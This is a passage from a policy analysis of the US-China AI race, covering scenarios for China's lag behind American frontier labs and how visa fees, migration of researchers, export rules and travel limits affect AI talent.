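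The six-month end of the range assumes that the gap stays at about tenfold and that copying continues to work. The 11-month end assumes a 20-fold gap and compute growing only 2.5-fold a year. An American crackdown on distillation would also lengthen the lag, towards 10.6 months if copying stopped altogether. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a distillation crackdown.

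The United States still wouldn't be certain to lead. In October 2026 only Claude Opus 5.5 scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), so a Chinese lab could happen to rank first on a given date, particularly if the leading American labs kept their best models private. Epoch AI noted in its introduction to the chip owners data that Nvidia was preparing to export H200 chips to China. If sales reached several hundred thousand chips a year, about ten percentage points of probability should move from this scenario to the next. Evidence that Huawei had run out of foreign memory should move a few points the other way.

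If its rivals' compute grew 3.3-fold a year, a Chinese lab would have to grow its own about 4.9-fold a year to go from a tenth of their compute to a third in three years (own calculation). On present estimates, Chinese chip factories can't support that growth. It would take a mixture of imported chips, chips rented abroad, a breakthrough in domestic memory production and probably a slowdown in America.

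Electricity could cause such a slowdown. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's large expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power also helps China make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. But electricity is an advantage only if a country has enough chips to use it, and China doesn't have enough.

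The lag formula gives zero in this scenario because copying would more than make up for a threefold gap. But a lab can't distill a model before its release, so a lag of up to four months is more realistic unless the Chinese lab is producing its own advances. With equal chips, talent would also become decisive, and China's larger supply of new researchers would begin to matter.

China's domestic clusters are worth watching, though headlines about their size can mislead. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, describes a 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou, made entirely from Chinese components, that could meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for running AI models. A frontier model trained entirely on such a cluster would be much stronger evidence for a forecast than the opening of another one. Revenue also matters because labs have to pay for chips. Osmonbekov cites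 an estimate from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. The low price wins customers, but each one brings in less money for chips.

**AI does most research.** We estimate a 45% probability that this happens within three years. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses experiments more efficiently than good human researchers on small, well-defined tasks, and that advantage has been doubling every three months. If the trend continued, the advantage would double twelve more times in three years. However, Google DeepMind still reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, and models remain poor at judging their own results.

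Compute would matter even more in this scenario, because chips would run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. Suppose that agents do 90% of the leader's research labour. A lab with the same human staff but a tenth of the chips then has about 14% of the leader's research effort, as calculated earlier. If the leader's methods improved tenfold a year, the other lab's would improve only about 1.4-fold unless it copied the leader. After one year, the leader's methods would be about seven times as efficient as the other lab's, and its effective compute about 70 times as large. The lag would grow from about 7 months to more than 13 (own calculations, with training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year).

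Copying would reduce that advantage if the leader released its models. But a lab whose systems were speeding up its research would have good reason to keep the best ones private, and followers could not distill those. In the same April essay, Epoch AI called AI-run research a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

The chance of American leadership is no higher here than in the first scenario, despite the larger expected lag, because fast progress makes every estimate less reliable. A follower that stole model weights could gain a year's work in a day, and an alarmed American government might slow its own labs. Released models might also fall far behind private ones, so the best released model could be Chinese while the best model overall was American.

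The clearest early sign would be faster progress at the labs, such as DeepMind's internal index rising above its trend for two or three quarters without a matching increase in compute. A widening lag on private tests, with no change in the supply of chips to China, would be another sign. If neither sign appears by the end of 2027, the probability of this scenario should fall to perhaps 30%, and most of the difference should go to the first scenario.

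## Judging visa rules and limits on researchers' movement

Neither the United States nor China can build a chip factory quickly, but either government can change its rules on researchers' movement in a day. Some of these rules aim to attract people, and others aim to stop them from leaving or from sharing what they know. Four questions help in judging any of them:

1. Whom does it move? A rule written for all skilled workers may hardly affect the few people who direct training runs.
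2. What would they have done otherwise? Refusing a visa changes little for someone who was about to turn down the job.
3. Who gains or loses their know-how? A researcher whom the United States turns away may join a Chinese lab, but may also join a Canadian university or the London office of an American company.
4. What would the same effect cost in chips or money? If a government can hold a rival back just as far by selling it fewer chips, it has less reason to turn researchers away.

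### Who stays and who goes home

The best evidence on what Chinese researchers in America do when they are free to choose comes from a Carnegie Endowment study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). From 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, Sheehan and Zhuang identified 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working at US institutions that year. By 2025, 87 still worked in the United States, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

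With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The central estimate works out to a little over 2% leaving each year (own calculations). Frontier labs lose 10% to 20% of their staff a year, so an American lab's know-how probably reaches other American companies several times faster than it reaches China through emigration.

The ten who went to China are disproportionately important. Two founded start-ups (one is Moonshot's Yang Zhilin), two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

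The other 87 stayed through a difficult period. From 2018 the US government delayed or restricted many Chinese students' visas and prosecuted a series of Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the government had racially profiled them. Most still preferred to stay, although the study doesn't cover how they reacted to the tighter rules of 2026.

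The study also leaves out people who never came. In 2019, 56% of the sampled researchers with a first degree from China were studying or working in the United States, and 37% were in China. More have stayed in China since then. Carnegie China, in its 2025 count, attributes this to job openings there and tighter US visa rules, Stan reports. Damien Ma, who co-wrote that count, describes both a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) and calls the Chinese AI industry "formidable".

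Very few people go the other way. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported in October that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. It is unclear whether that person is an American working in China or anyone who moved there from the United States. IANS, an Indian news agency, interpreted it the second way in its summary, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). The first seems more likely, because in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample one Chinese researcher returned for every nine who stayed. If so, the ratio shows that China attracts few foreigners but doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers return.

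### The fee on H-1B visas

The H-1B is the main US visa for skilled foreign employees. It lasts up to three years, and holders can usually renew it for three more. Companies can obtain at most 85,000 new ones a year, and the government holds a lottery when more apply. Universities and some research organisations are exempt from the cap.

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with each new H-1B petition, to curb abuses and protect American workers, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). A month later, the immigration service explained that the fee applied only to people outside the country. That spared most foreign AI graduates of American universities, since students account for most first-time petitions in the lottery, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview.

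Three courts then reached different results on the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. The American Institute of Physics gives the sequence of events in its guide for scientists, *Visa and immigration policy*. A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. In June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states, a judge in Massachusetts voided it as an unlawful tax. The government asked to keep the fee while it appealed, but an appeals court refused on July 24 (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump extended the fee in September for another year, but a third judge blocked it twelve days later because the government had not followed the required procedure. By late November the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had suspended the fee.

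DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a rule proposed in August, would also charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, nearly the same amount as the 2025 fee. It describes the money as a way to recover the costs of running the immigration system. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that, unlike the 2025 fee, the new fee would cover people already in the country.

The proposal would therefore apply to a company that hires a foreign student straight from an American doctoral programme, which is how labs find many of their researchers. The table shows the fee spread over a three-year visa (own calculations).

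| Recruit | Pay per year | Fee as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120,000 (assumed) | 29% |
| Junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic | $350,000 | 10% |
| Average Anthropic employee | $1.3 million | 3% |
| Superstar researcher | $30 million | 0.1% |

No frontier lab would lose a star researcher over this fee, but it would burden start-ups and companies outside AI, where a future elite researcher might take a first job.

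DHS expects its proposed H-1B fee to raise $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, which assumes that companies fill every place under the cap, according to *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, a notice from the US immigration service. Ricci, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that the government contradicts itself by counting on employers to pay the fee while praising it for discouraging them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also expects demand to fall sharply and argues that the law doesn't allow such a broad use of visa fees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If employers filed only half as many petitions, revenue would fall to $4.4 billion and 42,500 places would go unused (own calculation).

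### Other ways into the United States

Elite researchers have alternatives, such as the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability". It has no annual cap, and a researcher with well-known papers and a high salary is a strong candidate. The same evidence can support an application for a green card, which gives permanent residence. But US law limits the share of green cards that can go to people born in any one country, so applicants from China and India often wait for years.

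A rule that took effect in time for the March 2026 H-1B lottery replaced the random draw with one weighted by wages, according to the Visa Lawyer Blog. Applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries, while those at the lowest get one. Researchers at frontier labs will usually be at the highest level, so the change probably makes it easier for labs to hire them, though the proposed fee would make it more expensive.

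Graduates usually begin with a work permission called Optional Practical Training, which lets them work for one year, or three in technical subjects. In October 2026 the government proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who applies and $30,000 for each extension, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *U.S. Immigration Policy & Regulatory Updates* (2026). These charges and the proposed H-1B fee could add up to $203,265 for one computer science graduate who moves from a university to a company on a longer-term visa (own calculation). Most universities would probably not pay their share.

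In September 2026, a federal court blocked another rule, which would have ended foreign students' permission to stay for as long as their course lasts. The National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group, also lists a proposal to abolish the 60 days that H-1B workers have to find a new employer after losing a job. Losing this period would make it riskier for a foreign researcher to join a young company that might fail.

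The number of new international students was already falling before most of these proposals. *Policy actions against international students* (2026), from the Association of American Universities, a group of research institutions, cites federal data showing 17% fewer new international students in 2025–26 and 12% fewer graduate students. These figures cover all subjects and countries, so they may not reflect trends in AI doctoral programmes, where competition for places is intense.

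### China's efforts to recruit

China made entry easier in October 2025 by introducing the K visa, which young scientists and engineers can apply for without an employer's invitation. It also offers research grants, and Reuters reported in 2023 that a national programme called Qiming paid signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Chinese AI and chip firms are also giving engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan.

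These efforts bring home some prominent people. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists moves in the first half of 2026, including a Nobel Prize winner's. Ten people across all the sciences are too few to show a trend, and such lists leave out people who received an offer but stayed abroad.

Better evidence comes from Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang's 2023 study in *Science* of the Young Thousand Talents programme, which offered early-career scientists abroad money to move to China. Those who accepted were very able, but most were not the very best of the people who received offers. After moving, they published more papers as leaders of their own research than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams. The programme therefore raised the scientists' output as well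 as bringing them to China, but the gain depended on resources that a lab short of chips might not be able to offer.

### What studies of immigration policy have found

Economists have used changes in visa rules as natural experiments, much as they used the deaths of star scientists. In *The Supply Side of Innovation* (2010), William Kerr and William Lincoln studied changes in the H-1B cap, which Congress raised from 65,000 to 195,000 by 2001 and let drop back in 2004. Some American cities relied on the visas far more than others, so Kerr and Lincoln checked whether patenting in those cities rose and fell with the cap. They guessed inventors' ethnic backgrounds from their names.

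When the number of H-1B workers grew by 10%, patents by inventors with Indian and Chinese names grew by 1% to 4% more in cities one standard deviation above average in dependence on the program than in average cities. Inventors with English names did not patent less, so the newcomers don't seem to have pushed them out. However, the cap rose during the dotcom boom and fell after the crash, and the cities that relied on H-1B workers were often technology centres, so the boom and crash could explain some of the difference.

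A lottery removes that problem. In two years in the mid-2000s, the government drew lots among the applications companies submitted on the day the visas ran out, so winners and losers differed only by luck. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen (2022) compared these companies using tax and patent records and found that winning an extra visa had no significant effect on a company's patents. The new employee mostly replaced someone else the company would have hired. There was also some evidence that winning companies paid their workers less on average and made higher profits.

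Later work by Agostina Brinatti, Mingyu Chen and colleagues on the much larger lottery of April 2007 found more positive effects on jobs. Winning companies grew and didn't cut their employment of American-born workers. The studies cover different companies, and their results may differ partly because an extra programmer matters more to a firm that is trying to expand.

Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that American multinational companies hired 0.4 more people abroad for each visa the government refused, and the most international companies hired 0.9 more. The jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China. At these rates, a fee that stopped American companies from bringing in 1,000 foreign engineers would lead them to hire 400 to 900 more people abroad (own calculation). A frontier lab could easily hire abroad, because a researcher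 in Toronto can use a data centre in Texas, although American labs would be unlikely to open an office in China.

None of these studies covers elite AI researchers. Most of the H-1B holders in them were ordinary programmers and engineers, and a rare hire could still contribute a great deal even if the average one added no patents. Evidence from the émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians suggests that the host country's gain depends on whether newcomers can get the resources they need to work, and in AI they compete for chips.

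Other studies examine political hostility, which affects even people who could still get a visa. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, followed careers from 2016 to 2019, when relations between the United States and China worsened. Compared with other students, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Both groups tended to go to other English-speaking countries instead. Scientists in China also started citing American work less, with no visible harm to their output. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive.

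Ruixue Jia, Molly Roberts and colleagues found a related harm in medicine. After the US National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China produced less influential papers than those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the same disruption to collaboration also affected China, where the papers of researchers with American co-authors got worse relative to those of researchers with European co-authors. Research suffered in both countries, which is a problem for anyone who supports such measures as a way to hurt the other country.

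### Rules about what researchers may share

The United States also restricts what people may learn after they arrive. Its export regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If a chip company in California wants a Chinese engineer to see the plans for a controlled manufacturing process, it may need a licence from the Commerce Department, just as it would to send the plans to Shanghai. Employers petitioning for an H-1B or O-1 visa must state whether the job will require such a licence.

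The deemed export rule has large gaps for AI. It doesn't apply to published work, to research that a university intends to publish, or to green card holders. It covers only listed technologies, and most know-how about training models isn't listed. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the department dropped it four months later.

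A second kind of rule restricts Americans themselves. In October 2022, the same day it limited sales of advanced chips to China, the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. The term covers citizens, green card holders and anyone physically in the United States. Within days, American equipment companies recalled engineers from Chinese factories, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and Chinese chip companies had to decide what to do about executives with American passports.

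Some of those executives chose China. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, gave up his US citizenship. In October 2023 the department exempted most Americans who work for US and allied companies, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese companies. The rule's effect on chip production is hard to isolate because the ban on selling equipment came at the same time and probably mattered more.

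The rule covers only chips, so an American can legally join a Chinese lab and train models there. Some members of Congress want to go further. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have made it a crime for Americans to do AI research with Chinese institutions. Later that year the House approved the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal money to scientists who had recently worked with certain institutions in China and other adversary countries, but Congress removed it from the final defence bill. Both bills would have affected far more professors than lab employees, because American labs publish little and rarely work with Chinese universities.

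China limits its researchers' travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. Around the same time, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits keep researchers in China, but they also give those in California a reason not to return, which undermines the bonuses and visas meant to attract them.

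### Comparing these rules with chip controls

| Rule | What officials can check | Main way round it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip sales | Sales by a few manufacturers, but not every resale | Smuggling, or renting chips in a third country | Over one to three years |
| Deemed-export licences | An employer's paperwork, but not conversations | Remembering what one saw and changing jobs | Immediately, on paper |
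| 2022 rule on Americans | Who works at known factories | Giving up US citizenship | Within days |
| Refusing student visas | Every application | Studying elsewhere or at home | Five years or more |
| Chinese travel limits | Every departure | Staying abroad in the first place | Immediately |

Chips are easier to control than knowledge because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Even so, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024.

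Chip controls take time to work because the chips China already owns keep running, but those chips soon become a small part of what a frontier lab needs. If a leading lab's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a stock of chips that once matched it equals 30% of the leader's compute after one year and 9% after two (own calculation). A ban on sharing knowledge, by contrast, has its full effect at the start and weakens as the protected methods go out of date or reach rivals through papers and distillation.

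According to the forecast's lag formula, cutting a Chinese lab's training compute by a fifth puts it about one month further behind if the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. To cause the same delay through staff losses alone, the United States would have to remove roughly half of that lab's researchers for a year if staff account for a third of research effort, or two thirds if they account for a fifth (own calculations, treating all researchers as average and ignoring copying).

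Removing a few key people could slow a lab much more. If a lab lost the people who choose its experiments and each experiment became half as informative, its research effort would fall by 37%, delaying it by almost two months over a year (own calculation, with compute weighted at two thirds). If there were ten such people and each would accept $30 million a year, hiring them away would cost $300 million a year, about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in half a year.

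This calculation is speculative, since nobody knows whether such a group exists at any Chinese lab or whether its deputies could take over. But it does explain why a government might worry more about ten key researchers leaving than about ten thousand others, and China's travel limits seem aimed at this risk. It also suggests that the United States would compete better with China by admitting elite researchers than by keeping students out.

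### Working through one case

Members of Congress have proposed banning Chinese students in all subjects, which would include all Chinese graduate students in AI. A narrower ban has existed since 2020, when a presidential proclamation barred graduate students with links to Chinese institutions that support the military. CSET estimated that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year across the sciences.

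The rule changes where people in their twenties go, several years before anyone can tell which of them will become elite. It doesn't affect researchers already in American labs, except by making some feel unwelcome.

Without the ban, most of the students would have stayed in the United States. If a new class of 100 behaved like Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 87 would be working in the United States six years later and ten in China. The figure of 87 may be too high, because everyone in the sample had already published at a top conference and because China now offers better jobs. Suppose that with the ban, 75 of the 100 study and work in China and 25 go to other countries.

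| Where they work later | Students admitted | Students barred |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 0 |
| China | 10 | 75 |
| Other countries | 3 | 25 |

*Who gains or loses their know-how?* Under the ban, the United States would lose 87 researchers and China would gain 65. The ban would reduce China's supply of talent only if a researcher who returned from America were worth more than 7.5 trained at home (own calculation). That ratio looks too high for the typical graduate, since DeepSeek's team is mostly home-trained, though American training is valuable and Yang Zhilin alone might be worth that many. Even if only half the admitted students stayed in America and 47 returned to China, a returnee would have to be worth more than 1.6 home-trained researchers for the ban to hurt China, and the United States would still lose the half who would have stayed.

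Employing 87 people, the size of one barred class, would cost a lab about $113 million a year at Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.3 million each. If the lab spends its money well, it would get about as much research by spending the same sum on chips, which would buy roughly 3,200 at $35,000 each (own calculations). The loss of one class is therefore affordable. Ten years of barred classes would leave 870 people missing, worth $1.1 billion a year, and some of them would have been researchers whom no number of chips can replace. The United States could offset China's gain by withholding only a small number of additional chips, because a lab with few chips gets little from extra staff.

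A general ban does badly on three of the four questions. Its best feature is that officials can enforce it reliably, since every student has to apply for a visa. The proposed H-1B fee does somewhat better, because frontier labs can pay it or employ the person abroad. But most of the money would come from employers who have little to do with AI, and the fee would push some graduates towards China without improving security.

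### Whether restriction protects secrets or strengthens the rival

The first argument for restricting researchers' movement is that a government can't take knowledge back. A country that sells too many chips can stop selling them, and those chips will be obsolete in a few years, but an engineer who understands how a lab stabilises its largest training runs can pass that on for as long as it stays useful. Much of that knowledge is tacit, so controlling papers and files is not enough. Chinese law also requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on a researcher's family whatever the researcher's own views.

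Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A screening rule that kept one such person away from a lab's most sensitive systems might prevent a loss greater than what a hundred average researchers could contribute.

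Critics of restrictions usually reply that they send capable people to the rival country. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance on suspicion of communism, then prevented him from leaving for five years, partly so that what he knew would go out of date. It let him go to China in 1955, and although his secrets were old by then, he still had the ability to lead the country's missile programme. Similarly, an AI researcher's taste lasts for years, while a training recipe they know may lose its value in months.

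Restrictions also reduce the movement of ordinary researchers more than that of stars. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher called Li, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Losing that exchange of unwritten know-how would slow learning in China, but also in America, while Chinese labs are publishing some of the best methods.

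Both arguments have merit, and they mostly concern different rules. The fear of theft supports strict limits on who can access a lab's model weights, training code and unreleased results. Those limits should apply to people of every nationality, since American employees can also sell secrets or leave for a rival. The fear of theft gives much weaker support to refusing visas by country, because most of the people refused would never have seen a secret. If one of 1,000 Chinese-born engineers at Google stole secrets, as Linwei Ding did, that would justify tighter access rules inside the company, but excluding all 1,000 would mean they did their work for someone else.

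The balance could change if far more researchers began returning to China, or if labs came to depend on secrets that stayed valuable for years. Repeating Sheehan and Zhuang's study with the researchers who were in the United States in 2025 would show whether more were returning. If 30 of the next 100, rather than 10, left within six years, that would weaken the case for admitting students but strengthen the case for persuading them to stay.
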